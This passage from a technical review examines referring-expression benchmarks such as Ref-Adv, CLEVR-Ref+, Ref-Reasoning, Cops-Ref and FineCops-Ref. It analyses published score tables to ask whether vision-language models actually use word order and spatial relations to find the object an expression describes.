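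Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed the general method for several language tasks in the same year. They used the term "contrast set" for test items altered slightly so that the right answer changes. In their version, a dataset's creators write the altered items, whereas Ref-Adv 2020 used crowdworkers.

### What four systems scored

The team trained four systems on normal RefCOCOg expressions and tested them in the given-box setting. CMN (2016) and GroundNet (2018) break an expression into parts. MattNet extends CMN with a more flexible way of weighting the parts. ViLBERT has no component for grammar or relations, but it had already been trained on 3.3 million captioned images.

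| System | Full test | Full test, words shuffled | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.80% | 57.6% | 67.11% | 54.47% | 42.90% |
| CMN | 69.40% | 66.4% | 69.55% | 68.63% | 49.50% |
| MattNet | 78.51% | 75.3% | 80.96% | 65.94% | 54.64% |
| ViLBERT | 83.63% | 71.4% | 85.93% | 72.00% | 70.90% |

ViLBERT's headline score is the average of its scores on the easy and hard items, weighted by their shares:

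$$0.837 \times 85.93 + 0.163 \times 72.00 \approx 71.9 + 11.7 = 83.6$$

If ViLBERT had failed every hard item, it would still have scored about 72%, which is more than CMN gets on the full test. Solving every hard item would have raised its score by only 4.6 points. About 1,130 of its 1,570 errors are on easy items, so work on recognising objects and attributes would raise overall accuracy more than work on word order.

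Cirik and colleagues retrained CMN on scrambled text, which left open whether a CMN trained on normal text uses word order. The shuffled column shows results for models trained on normal text and tested on scrambled text. CMN lost 3.0 points, the same as the retrained version, so the ordinary CMN makes little use of word order. MattNet lost about as little. ViLBERT lost 12.2 points, either because it uses word order or because the unfamiliar input hurt its performance.

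The team examined this further with 1,500 expressions from each set. Shuffling the words lowered ViLBERT's score by 11.3 points on Ref-Easy, where most people don't need the word order, and by 21.6 points on Ref-Hard. The drop on Ref-Easy is a rough measure of how much unfamiliar input, or being worse than people at reconstructing sentences, lowers the score. The further drop of about ten points on Ref-Hard is better evidence that the model relies on word order where people do.

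### CMN and the missing gap

CMN does almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy (68.63% and 69.55%), while MattNet drops by 15.0 points and ViLBERT by 13.9. But shuffling the words barely affects CMN, so it can't be using their order to solve the hard items. It probably relies on biases in the dataset, since a version that saw no text at all picked the target 41% of the time. The first split alone would therefore overstate how well CMN handles word order.

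Rewriting makes those habits point to the wrong object, and CMN falls by 19 points to 49.50%. Some of the drop could come from the new wording, which is longer and was written by different people given a different task. But ViLBERT lost only 1.1 points between the two sets, and people did equally well on both, so the new expressions can't be much harder. Splitting the items by human judgement identifies those for which *people* need word order, but a model may solve them another way. Only rewriting the expressions to refer to a different object shows whether it does.

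A system that gives the same answer to both versions of an item can be right on only one of them, so its accuracies on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv 2020 should sum to at most about 100. The limit is approximate because the rewrites change some words and there are about 2.4 rewrites per hard item. GroundNet's scores sum to 97, which a system that ignores word order could achieve, even though GroundNet is the system that follows a grammatical parse. The paper suggests that the parses often fail to match how the objects relate. CMN's scores sum to 118, MattNet's to 121 and ViLBERT's to 143, so ViLBERT must have got both versions right for at least four items in ten. When the team shuffled the words, ViLBERT's scores of 51.1% and 50.2% summed to 101. It was apparently narrowing the choice to two objects and then guessing.

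The paper's conclusion that existing methods "fail to exploit linguistic structure" therefore fits GroundNet, CMN and MattNet better than ViLBERT. ViLBERT's advantage is weak evidence that RefCOCOg teaches word order, since ViLBERT could have learned it from captions during pretraining.

### Two attempts at a remedy

The team tried to make ViLBERT more sensitive to structure. The first method was contrastive training, which penalises the model when a wrong pairing fits about as well as the right one. For an image *i*, an expression *e* and a target box *b*, and another training example with *i′*, *e′* and *b′*, the loss is

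$$L(i,e,b) = F\big[\ell(i,e,b) - \ell(i,e',b) - \tau\big]_+ + F\big[\ell(i,e,b) - \ell(i',e,b') - \tau\big]_+$$

Here *ℓ* is ViLBERT's ordinary loss, which is low when the expression fits the box. The subscript plus sign replaces negative values with zero. *F* either sums over the wrong pairings or takes only the worst one. The paper subtracts the margin *τ*, but losses of this kind normally add it, so the sign may be a misprint.

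The second method alternated training between RefCOCOg and questions from GQA, sharing most of the network between the two tasks. A program generated GQA's 22 million questions from Visual Genome's scene graphs. The team used the 1.42 million that involve relations, such as whether there is a boy in a red hat standing next to a yellow bus.

| Training | Full test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv 2020 |
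|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg only | 83.63% | 85.93% | 72.00% | 70.90% |
| Contrastive, sum of wrong pairings | 83.00% | 85.93% | 70.60% | 72.30% |
| Contrastive, worst wrong pairing | 82.70% | 86.58% | 70.46% | 73.35% |
| Joint with GQA relational questions | 84.30% | 86.23% | 73.79% | 73.92% |

Contrastive training gained up to 2.5 points on the rewritten items and lost about 1.5 on the hard ones. It probably did so little because its wrong expressions were drawn at random from the same training batch. Most of them would describe an unrelated photograph, and a model can tell a couch from a slice of pizza without using word order. To learn order, it would need wrong expressions that use the same words in a different order. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had already trained models on rewritten examples for language tasks, but this team had rewritten only test items.

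The contrastive scores are also slightly inconsistent. The weighted average of the easy and hard scores in the "worst wrong pairing" row is 83.95%, but the paper reports 82.70% for the full test. This 1.25-point discrepancy is nearly as large as the losses on hard items.

Joint training with GQA improved the scores on all three sets, by 1.8 points on the hard items and 3.0 on the rewritten ones. The first gain is 28 items out of 1,568 and could be chance. The second is about 110 items out of 3,704 and probably isn't, although the paper doesn't say how much the scores vary between training runs. Other experiments in the paper's appendix weaken the case that GQA's questions about relations taught the model relations. When ViLBERT trained on GQA first and RefCOCOg afterwards, it got 70.78% on the rewritten items, no better than without GQA. Training first on VQA, an ordinary collection of questions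 about images, gave 72.96%, two thirds of the gain from joint training with GQA, without any special focus on relations. Joint training with VQA didn't improve the score (70.82%).

In a follow-up, *Mind the Context* (2021), Akula, Gella and colleagues returned to modular systems like CMN and reported that changing how the modules take in context improved accuracy by up to 10.4 points on CC-Ref+, another contrast set.

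### Scores on the rewritten items since 2020

Three later papers report results on Ref-Adv 2020, but none reports Ref-Easy or Ref-Hard, so their Ref-Adv scores can be compared only with scores on the full RefCOCOg test. *NAVER* (Zhixi Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers specialist models, meaning detectors trained to locate objects from text. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) adds multimodal language models, and *VIRO* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds systems that turn an expression into a small program. In the table, the VIRO row comes from the *VIRO* paper, the last two rows from *NePTune*, and the rest from *NAVER*. The models had to find their own boxes, so their scores are not comparable with those of ViLBERT and the others from 2020.

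| Model | Trained on the RefCOCO family | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Adv 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-L | no | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| GroundingDINO-T | no | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| GroundingDINO-B | yes | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| SimVG | yes | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Florence-2-L | yes | 90.9% | 71.8% |
| NAVER, using Florence-2-L | yes, through Florence-2-L | 91.6% | 75.4% |
| VIRO, using GroundingDINO-T | no | 66.3% | 63.8% |
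| InternVL2.5-8B | not stated | not reported | 76.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | not stated | not reported | 81.1% |

Florence-2-L and SimVG, which were trained on the RefCOCO family, score 19 and 14 points lower on the rewritten items than on RefCOCOg. GLIP-L and GroundingDINO-T, which were not, score about the same on both. This is what we would expect if training on these datasets taught habits that fail on rewritten items. But the models trained on RefCOCO still beat the other two on the rewritten items by at least 11 points, so they learned more than habits. Scoring 60% on both tests is not evidence that a detector understands word order, since it can be equally bad at both.

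GroundingDINO is the closest comparison because its T and B versions share a design, though B is larger and had trained on the RefCOCO family. In Cai and colleagues' results, B scores 19.7 points higher than T on RefCOCOg and 17.5 points higher on the rewritten items, so nearly all of the improvement carries over. But Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured B at only 60.85% on the same rewritten items, close to T, which had not trained on RefCOCO. The two papers' figures for Florence-2-L are within a tenth of a point of each other, so they may have used different copies of GroundingDINO-B. Until the discrepancy is resolved, comparing T and B can't show whether the training helped.

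Adding explicit reasoning about relations to a detector can raise its score, though usually not by much. NAVER has a language model translate the expression into logical rules, then checks each object's attributes and relations against them. This adds 0.7 points to Florence-2-L on RefCOCOg and 3.6 on the rewritten items, as we would expect if relational skill makes little difference on RefCOCOg. VIRO, which runs programs with steps such as "find the objects to the left of this one", shows the opposite pattern, adding 6.8 points to GroundingDINO-T on RefCOCOg but only 3.3 on the rewritten items.

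Park and colleagues say that VIRO substantially outperforms earlier program-based systems on Ref-Adv 2020. This is true if crashed programs count as wrong answers, because VIRO's programs almost never crash. Among the items where each system's program ran, VIRO got 64.2%, HYDRA 65.8%, and ViperGPT 64.8%. VIRO's advantage comes from writing programs that run, which has little to do with understanding relations.

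The highest score in the three papers is 87.3%, for NAVER using GroundingDINO-B. It looks anomalous, because the same system gets only 75.9% on RefCOCOg, below the 80.3% of GroundingDINO-B alone. The next highest is 81.1%, for Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model. Adding the explicit reasoning of Kamali and Kordjamshidi's system left Qwen2-VL-7B at 80.9% but raised InternVL2.5-8B from 76.1% to 78.1%. The three papers test only small multimodal models from 2024 on these items, so the 15-point gap between Qwen2-VL-7B and the human score may reflect the models' size and age more than what current models can do.

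## Generated expressions with a known number of reasoning steps

A program that generates a phrase like "the cup on the table" can record whether the reader needs "on the table" to identify the cup. People who write such phrases leave no such record. The program starts from a scene whose objects, attributes and relations someone has already listed, builds the expression from that list, and can count how many objects fit the whole phrase and each part of it. Every expression comes with the steps that lead to the target, such as finding the table, finding what stands on it and keeping the cup. The program can also counteract bias, for instance by choosing rare relations more often than they occur naturally.

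Researchers built three datasets this way in 2019 and 2020. CLEVR-Ref+ uses rendered images of simple shapes, while Ref-Reasoning and Cops-Ref use photographs with human-annotated scene graphs.

### Rendered shapes in CLEVR-Ref+

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reuses the images of CLEVR, a question-answering test whose scenes contain three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. It turns CLEVR's question templates into expression templates, usually by dropping part of the question. For example, "Are there any green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere?" becomes "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". Each template comes with a program, a list of steps that a computer can run on the scene. For this expression, the program finds the brown sphere, selects everything to its left, and keeps the green cylinders. The dataset has ten expressions for each of 100,000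 images.

To bring the phrases closer to what people write, the team counted words in RefCOCO+ and found two common patterns that CLEVR lacked. Ordinal and distance words such as "third" or "closest" appeared in 5.8% of the expressions, and remarks on visibility such as "barely seen" in 4.6%. The team added both to the templates. Spatial words such as "behind" and "near" appeared in 23.9% of RefCOCO+ expressions, even though the game banned location words.

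In CLEVR's original generator, coin flips determined which of an object's four attributes to mention. Expressions usually mentioned several, and Liu and colleagues noticed that these often identified the target without the relation. Their generator counts the objects that each combination of attributes would leave, and samples evenly over those counts. This makes the relation necessary more often, but they don't report how often. The generator's final check requires only that at least one object fits the expression.

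Many expressions refer to several objects, so systems that pick one box can handle only the 222,569 expressions (32%) with a single target. Systems that mark pixels can handle all of them. The table gives accuracy for SLR and MattNet, which pick boxes, and average IoU between the predicted and true pixels for RMI and IEP-Ref, so scores aren't comparable between the two pairs.

| Type of expression | SLR | MattNet | RMI | IEP-Ref |
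|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 62.7% | 56.6% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| One spatial relation | 56.9% | 62.3% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Two in a chain | 57.0% | 63.4% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Three in a chain | 58.4% | 62.4% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Two joined by "and" | 59.4% | 72.3% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Same attribute as another object | 44.4% | 45.4% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| All expressions | 57.7% | 60.9% | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Ordinal phrases such as "the second sphere from left" were the hardest. Among expressions without a relation, RMI's IoU was 0.91 when there was no ordinal and 0.27 when there was one. The other systems' scores also dropped, but by less. A system can identify a red sphere by its color alone, but to find the second from the left it has to compare all the spheres. Expressions like "the things that have the same size as the red sphere" require a similar comparison, and every system did badly on them. A system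 that failed on every ordinal in RefCOCO+ would lose about six points at most, so that benchmark could hardly have revealed the weakness.

Accuracy barely changed when expressions went from one spatial relation to three. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has grasped one spatial relation has little trouble applying several. That is plausible for IEP-Ref, which does well throughout. SLR and MattNet, which are wrong about four times in ten, may instead use only the relation nearest the target and ignore the rest of the chain, which would also keep their accuracy flat.

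### Looking inside the module network

IEP-Ref is a module network, with a small neural network for each kind of step. One module might select red objects and another find objects to the left of the current one. A separate network translates the expression into a program, the modules run in the program's order, and a final module called Segment marks the target's pixels. When the translator was trained on 9,000 example programs, it got 87.3% of programs right and IEP-Ref's IoU was 0.76. With 700,000, these rose to 99.3% and 0.81. Giving the system the correct programs raised the IoU only to 0.82.

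Since all modules pass on data of the same shape, Liu and colleagues could attach Segment after any step to see which objects the network had selected. They compared each selection with the correct intermediate answer, which the generator had recorded. The two matched closely except after Unique, a module that should pass on the one object the previous steps have found. There the IoU fell by 0.66 on average. The output often looked like everything except that object, and the next module restored the correct selection.

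The team calls this the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. It is good evidence that the visual steps mostly do, and the same check is impossible on RefCOCO, which records no intermediate answers. But IEP-Ref received the correct programs in this experiment, so the result does not measure how well it understands language. Unique also shows that a network can reach the right answer through a step that does something other than its name suggests.

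The team also tested IEP-Ref on 10,000 expressions that matched no object, a kind not included in its training. It correctly marked nothing for a little more than a quarter of them.

### Unseen combinations of colour and shape

Balanced sampling removes only the biases that the designers thought of. CLEVR includes a test of how a remaining bias affects models. In the training images for this test, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, while the test images swap the two sets of colours. A model that has learned "purple means cylinder" will fail on purple cubes. On the referring-expression version of this test, Liu and colleagues found a very small drop in scores for systems that pick boxes and a larger one for systems that mark pixels. But the box-picking systems scored only about 60%, so their scores may have had less room to fall.

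*MDETR* (2021) introduced a detector of the same name that processes the text together with the image and has no special part for relations. It found the target of every single-object expression in the CLEVR-Ref+ validation set, compared with 60.9% for MattNet and 80.1% for a specialised network called MGA-Net. So a network doesn't need a relation module like CMN's to learn relations among simple shapes. The researchers had also trained MDETR to find the related objects, which the RefCOCO datasets don't label.

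The same detector's accuracy on CLEVR's questions fell from 99.8% to 76.7% when the colours were swapped. On questions about an object's shape, it fell from 99.98% to 34.68%. The network had apparently learned to infer shape from colour, so its near-perfect scores on familiar combinations of shape and colour were misleading. According to a survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), many models with near-perfect scores on CLEVR also did substantially worse on the swapped colours.

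### Photographs in Ref-Reasoning

Success on coloured blocks may not carry over to photographs, so *Graph-Structured Referring Expression Reasoning in The Wild* (Yang, Li and Yu, 2020) uses generated expressions about real scenes. Its dataset, Ref-Reasoning, has 791,956 expressions for 83,989 photographs from GQA, whose scene graphs are a cleaned-up version of those in Visual Genome. The dataset covers 1,664 types of object, 308 relations and 610 attributes.

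The generator picks a target and a number from one to five, then selects that many connected objects from the scene graph. It fills in a template that suits the way they connect and runs the program. It keeps the expression only if exactly one object in the scene graph fits. To balance the data, it picks the most common objects and relations less often and favours expressions with three or four objects.

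A unique target does not guarantee that the relations are necessary, so Yang and colleagues gave each expression a difficulty level. This is the number of objects in the shortest part of the expression that still identifies the target:

$$d(e) = \min \{\, n(e') : e' \text{ is part of } e \text{ and fits only the target} \,\}$$

Here *n(e′)* is the number of objects that the part *e′* mentions. If a photograph has only one bottle, "the bottle on a table beside a plate" has difficulty 1, because "the bottle" is enough. With a second bottle on a shelf, the difficulty is 2. With another bottle on a different table that has no plate beside it, the difficulty is 3. An expression needs a relation exactly when its difficulty is 2 or more. The RefCOCO family lacks this information.

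All the models in the next table were trained on Ref-Reasoning and chose among given boxes. CNN+LSTM scores how well each object matches the whole expression and cannot compare objects. DGA and CMRIN use the expression to guide how they combine information about each object with information about its neighbours. SGMN comes from the team that built Ref-Reasoning.

| Model | One object | Two | Three | Four or more | All test items |
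|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 10.57% | 13.11% | 14.21% | 11.32% | 12.15% |
| CNN+LSTM | 75.29% | 51.85% | 46.26% | 32.45% | 42.43% |
| DGA | 73.14% | 54.63% | 48.48% | 37.63% | 45.87% |
| CMRIN | 79.20% | 56.87% | 50.07% | 35.29% | 45.87% |
| SGMN | 79.71% | 61.77% | 55.57% | 41.89% | 51.39% |
| SGMN without the relation step | 79.14% | 48.51% | 45.97% | 31.57% | 41.88% |

Yang and colleagues don't say whether "number of objects" here means the difficulty level or the number of objects the expression mentions. They describe the groups as needing different numbers of reasoning steps, which suggests the difficulty level. If they mean the number of objects mentioned, some items in the later columns can be solved without using all their relations.

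Because the overall scores are weighted averages of the columns, they imply that about a tenth of the test items have one object and a little over half have four or more. This mix is very different from that of the RefCOCO family.

SGMN leads CNN+LSTM by 4 points on one-object items and by 9 to 10 points in all the other columns. The extra components for modeling relations therefore help as soon as an expression has a second object, but the advantage doesn't grow with a third or fourth.

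Errors in recognising objects could explain most of SGMN's fall from 80% to 42%, so the fall does not show that the model is bad at relations. If SGMN had an 80% chance of identifying each object and never made a mistake about a relation, it would get all the objects right 64% of the time with two objects, 51% with three and 41% with four. Its actual scores of 62%, 56% and 42% are close to that. The calculation is crude, since a mistake about a related object doesn't always lead to the wrong target.

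### What the relation step adds

SGMN parses the expression into a small graph and works from the outermost object towards the target. For "the blanket on the chair to the left of the lamp", it scores every object in the photograph as a possible lamp, then uses those scores to find the chair, and the chair to find the blanket. It passes the scores from one object to the next with

$$\lambda^{\text{new}}_n = \sum_{j} \gamma_{n,j}\, \lambda_j$$

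where *λⱼ* is how well object *j* matches the lamp and *γₙ,ⱼ* is how well objects *n* and *j* fit the relation "to the left of". An object scores high if it stands in the right relation to something that looks like a lamp. SGMN then combines this with how well the object itself matches "chair". To save computation, it considers relations only between an object and its five nearest neighbours, so it has no direct way to use a relation between distant objects.

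Removing this step and retraining left accuracy on one-object items almost unchanged, at 79.14%, but lowered it by 13.3 points on two-object items and by about 10 on longer expressions. These drops are consistent with the step handling relations. However, removing only the rescaling that keeps scores between −1 and 1, while keeping the relation step, lowered accuracy on two-object items by nearly as much, 12.3 points. The network may be sensitive to design changes in general, so the 13-point drop probably doesn't reflect the contribution of relations alone.

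### Why structured models did no better on RefCOCO

On Ref-Reasoning, SGMN beat CMRIN by 4.3 points when both used the same improved image features. On RefCOCOg, SGMN led by 0.8 points (81.42% against 80.66%). On testA, the test images with several people, CMRIN led by 1.0 point on RefCOCO and 2.3 on RefCOCO+. Yang and colleagues call CMRIN "holistic", meaning it doesn't follow a grammatical parse. They report that holistic models usually beat structured ones on the RefCOCO family. They attribute this to the many simple descriptions without relations in these datasets, on which the shallow correlations that holistic models learn work well.

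Their own results suggest that parsing errors also play a part. Replacing MattNet's learned weighting of the words with a parser lowered its accuracy from 78.12% to 73.72% on RefCOCOg and from 85.26% to 79.71% on testA of RefCOCO. DGA also lost accuracy with a parser. A player's hurried phrase, such as "giraffe on left", gives a parser little grammatical structure to use, and attaching a word to the wrong noun hurts accuracy. Expressions from templates have regular grammar, so a parser should make few mistakes on them.

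Both explanations may be true, and either would make RefCOCO a poor guide for anyone designing a model to handle relations.

### Cops-Ref and its distracting images

Chen and colleagues also generated expressions from GQA's scene graphs, but changed both the expressions and the test. Their 148,712 expressions follow six logic forms, which can be combined. *Chain* links objects in sequence, as in "the girl touching the donut on the table". *And* requires two relations at once, and *or* requires at least one of two. *Order* counts along a direction ("the first glass from the left"), *same* matches an attribute of another object, and *not* excludes an attribute ("the apple that is not red").

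These expressions average 14.4 words. One of them describes a cat on the left that is sleeping and resting on a white towel. The team concedes that "the cat on the left" would probably be enough to find it in its own photograph. It therefore added other photographs to the test. For each expression a model has to search the target's photograph and twelve more, three of each of these kinds:

- DiffCat: no object of the target's category
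- Cat: an object of the target's category
- Cat&attr: an object with the target's category and attributes
- Cat&cat: all the objects that the expression mentions, but in different relations

This gives an average of 262.5 candidate boxes, of which 20.3 belong to the target's category. Ten of the thirteen photographs contain that category, so each has about two such objects. A single Cops-Ref photograph therefore has fewer distractors of the target's category than a RefCOCO photograph, and the dataset's difficulty comes mainly from the added photographs.

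The next table shows accuracy with only the target's photograph, with one kind of distracting image added, and with all twelve distracting images added. GroundeR is a simple baseline that Chen and colleagues retrained for each version of the text.

| Model | Target's photo only | DiffCat | Cat | Cat&attr | Cat&cat | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
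| GroundeR, full text | 75.7% | 60.2% | 38.5% | 35.7% | 38.9% | 19.1% |
| GroundeR, words shuffled | 58.5% | 41.8% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| GroundeR, nouns and adjectives | 68.8% | 53.1% | 32.6% | 29.6% | 32.7% | 15.2% |
| GroundeR, image only | 27.1% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| MattNet | 77.9% | 69.1% | 45.2% | 42.5% | 45.8% | 26.3% |
| MattNet, hard negatives | 78.4% | 70.5% | 54.4% | 46.8% | 52.0% | 33.8% |

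Shuffling the words lowered GroundeR's accuracy in the full test from 19.1% to 13.1%, a relative drop of 31%, and keeping only nouns and adjectives lowered it by 20%. In Cirik and colleagues' experiments on RefCOCOg, the same changes lowered CMN's accuracy by 4% and 3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammar and relations matter more in Cops-Ref. That is probably right, but the difference between the two models could account for some of the gap. Shuffling also does more damage to longer sentences, whether or not a relation is necessary. And in templated expressions the target is nearly always the first noun, so shuffling destroys a cue that is more reliable than in ordinary writing.

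The image-only results are weaker evidence than they look. Chen and colleagues compare their 2.2% with the 40.1% that an image-only model got on RefCOCOg, but their model had to choose among some 260 boxes. With only the target's photograph, it got 27.1%, about four times the random rate, while image-only models on RefCOCOg got twice the random rate. The photograph therefore still reveals a lot about which object is the target in Cops-Ref, because things like women and shirts are frequent targets in both training and test. Ref-Reasoning seems to have less of this bias, since its image-only score was 12.15% on photographs from the same collection.

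Ordinal phrases were the hardest kind in CLEVR-Ref+ but the easiest in Cops-Ref, probably because CLEVR-Ref+ requires harder counting. A CLEVR-Ref+ expression can refer to the seventh object from the right. In a photograph with two glasses, a model only has to tell left from right, and MattNet has a component for an object's position among others of its type.

### The same objects in different relations

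Cat&cat images contain a cat and a towel but not a cat on a towel, so they should be the best test of relations. But MattNet scored about the same with them (45.8%) as with images that merely contained another cat (45.2%).

Two very different kinds of model could produce such a tie. A model that ignores the towel is misled by the extra cat equally often in both cases. A model that correctly applies "resting on the towel" rejects the wrong cat in both cases. A model that looks for a cat and a towel in the same photograph without checking how they relate would do worse on Cat&cat, because it finds both only there.

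GroundeR's results favour the first reading. The version that saw only nouns and adjectives also scored about the same on both sets, with 32.6% on Cat images and 32.7% on Cat&cat. Restoring the other words, including the relations, raised these scores by 5.9 and 6.2 points. If GroundeR had used relations to reject wrong cats, the relation words should have helped clearly more with the images that differ only in their relations.

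MattNet's results after further training also support this. Chen and colleagues trained it on hard negatives, which are wrong regions and expressions from other photographs that resemble the right ones. For each training item, they sampled negatives of the same category, favouring those with similar phrases for the subject, location or relationship. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points with Cat images and by 6.2 points with Cat&cat, so Cat&cat became the harder of the two (52.0% against 54.4%). MattNet may have begun to use the related object without fully learning the relation, or the training may have taught it finer distinctions between cats, which help less when the second photograph resembles the first.

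Most of the gain came from drawing negatives from the target's category. Random negatives from the whole dataset raised the full-test score from 26.3% to 27.6%, random negatives of the target's category raised it to 32.2%, and the more elaborate sampling reached 33.8%. The small gain from whole-dataset negatives fits the small gains Akula and colleagues got from random wrong pairings.

The conditions can't show whether models learn relations or rely on shallow cues, because Cat&cat images don't have to match the target's attributes. If the expression mentions a black cat and the Cat&cat image shows a white one on the floor beside a towel, a model can rule that image out by colour alone. A clean test would change only the relation, and none of the four conditions does that.

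### Does accuracy fall because of the extra steps?

In *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested several models on Cops-Ref without its distracting images. The models saw only the target's photograph and had to produce their own boxes. The specialist detector Grounding DINO got 70.9% and the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL got 67.0%. OWL-ViT, a detector that received only the name of the target's category, got 56.3%.

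So a system given only the word "cat" achieves most of the best score. The team also counted objects with Grounding DINO and found that only 4,730 of the 12,586 test photographs contain more than one of anything the expression mentions. If those counts are right, the category alone identifies the target in the other 62%.

Accuracy fell as the number of spatial relations grew, but it also fell for the detector that never saw them:

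| Spatial relations | Items | Grounding DINO | Qwen2.5-VL | MGA-Net | OWL-ViT, category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,202 | 73.9% | 66.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| One | 3,787 | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Two | 7,417 | 69.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 52.4% |
| Three | 180 | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 55.0% |

OWL-ViT's score falls 15 points from no relations to two. Harder text can't explain the drop, so the photographs must be harder, probably because they contain more lookalikes, as Tumu and colleagues suggest. Grounding DINO's lead over OWL-ViT grows from 6 points with no relations to 17 with two, so the rest of the expression is more useful in the two-relation photographs, even though the scores are lower. MGA-Net, which was trained on Cops-Ref, stays level throughout but scores below Grounding DINO in every row.

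Separating the reasoning steps from the photographs requires expressions in which every relation is necessary. *SATURN* (Kamali, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, 3D FORCE-REF, with 2,088 expressions about rendered scenes of 6 to 12 vehicles and horses. Each expression has zero to six relations ("hops"), and the generator accepts it only if no smaller set of its relations would identify the target.

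The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80% on expressions with no relations to 33% on those with six, and that of the open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 74% to 29%. SATURN, which estimates a 3D layout of the scene and runs a program on it, fell from 94% to 67%. The arrangement of the relations mattered more than their number. Accuracy stayed about level as chains of relations grew longer, but the language models did worse when several relations attached to one object. Accuracy was lowest when expressions mixed the two arrangements. With four hops, Gemini got 53% on chains and 41% on mixtures.

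Many items also show the scene from several cameras or use directions from an object's own viewpoint, such as the truck's left, so relations are not the only difficulty. Some models' scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-VL-235B got 0.67%, less than the 1.53% for random choice, although nearly all its answers were valid boxes. It may have written its coordinates on a different scale from the one used for scoring, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it understands relations.

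The flat scores on chains agree with *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests models with questions instead of referring expressions. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 1.9 points higher on the 509 questions that chain several spatial relations than on the 385 with one. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is seeing a single relation correctly, and that combining several adds little to it. But they counted the relations from the wording of the question, so some may not have been needed to answer it.

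### Templates, annotation errors and simple scenes

Generated expressions sound unnatural. CLEVR-Ref+ has phrases such as "the second one of the shiny cylinder(s) from right", and Cops-Ref uses a vocabulary of only 1,596 words. A model trained on such language can fail on ordinary wording. MDETR answered 99.7% of CLEVR's template questions correctly but only 59.9% of questions that people had written about the same kind of images. Training on some of the human questions raised its accuracy on them to 81.7%. The human questions also require kinds of reasoning that the templates lack, so wording explains only part of the gap.

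This objection is less serious for data based on photographs. A model trained only on Cops-Ref still found many of the targets in RefCOCO, so the templates evidently teach something that carries over. Newer datasets, such as *FineCops-Ref* (2024), also use a language model to rephrase the templates.

Errors in the scene graphs are a bigger problem, because the generator relies entirely on the graphs. If the annotators missed a second cup on the table, "the cup on the table" counts as unique, and a system that picks the second cup is marked wrong. Chen and colleagues found missing and incorrect annotations in GQA, and checked their test set by hand to discard the affected items. Yang and colleagues removed unnatural relations such as "nose left of eyes" but describe no such check of the test expressions.

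No figure is available for how many GQA annotations are wrong, but *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) audited a different set of scene graphs and found errors in 5.5% of the objects and 7.1% of the relations. The researchers regard this as high quality. If errors occurred independently at those rates, 17% of expressions with two objects and one relation would contain at least one error, as would 36% of those with four objects and three relations. Not every error changes the answer, but some of the decline on Ref-Reasoning's longer expressions could come from wrong labels rather than from the models.

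Rendered scenes have no such errors, because the program that draws them has the exact position of every object. But the objects are easy to recognize, so a high score such as MDETR's 100% is weak evidence about photographs. A low score is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds 80% of the targets in 3D FORCE-REF when the expression contains no relations and 33% when it contains six, and poor recognition of vehicles can't explain the whole difference.

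Some newer tests require several reasoning steps in real, cluttered scenes. In RefSpatial-Bench, from *RoboRefer* (2025), more than 70% of the tasks need more than one step and some need five. A small model trained on a companion dataset of spatial expressions beat Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17.4 points. This suggests that training on expressions with several steps can teach skills that work outside rendered scenes. But the models differ in much more than that training data, so the comparison can't show how much the expressions contributed.

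## Expressions with one detail made false

Suppose a photograph shows a single cup, on a table. If the expression "the cup on the table" is changed to "the cup under the table", it no longer describes anything in the photograph. A model that uses the relation should then pick no object, or at least be less confident in its answer. A model that only looks for a cup should respond the same way to both expressions, because only the preposition has changed.

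A false expression can test a relation even if the photograph contains no other object of the same kind. It can test "on" in the photograph with one cup, although nobody needs that word to find the cup. A false expression is also normal English, unlike scrambled text, so a change in the model's response is less likely to be caused by unfamiliar input.

### How FineCops-Ref builds its items

Like Cops-Ref, *FineCops-Ref* starts from GQA's scene graphs. A program picks a target and the attributes and relations that single it out, then fills in a template. GPT-3.5 rewrites the result in more natural, varied English, and human annotators discard wrong or ambiguous test items. The rewriting matters because the templates always put the target first. CogVLM, a multimodal language model, found 71.18% of the targets from the raw templates and 64.73% after rewriting, so part of its success came from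 the fixed word order.

Each true expression has a difficulty level based on what the photograph requires, however long the text is:

- Level 1: no other object has the target's category.
- Level 2: there is a rival of the same category, and one attribute or relation is enough to rule it out.
- Level 3: finding the target takes two or more attributes or relations.

The test set has 5,730 expressions at level 1, 3,404 at level 2 and only 471 at level 3, so the category is enough for 60% of all expressions. Levels 2 and 3 can involve attributes as well as relations, so a high score there does not prove that a model understands relations.

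The 9,814 false expressions were made by altering true ones. A language model replaces an object, an attribute or a relation with something of the same kind that contradicts it. Its instructions rule out near-synonyms, such as "next to" for "near". Other items swap two objects or two attributes. A relation is replaced in 1,891 items. The dataset also records whether the change concerns the target or something else in the expression.

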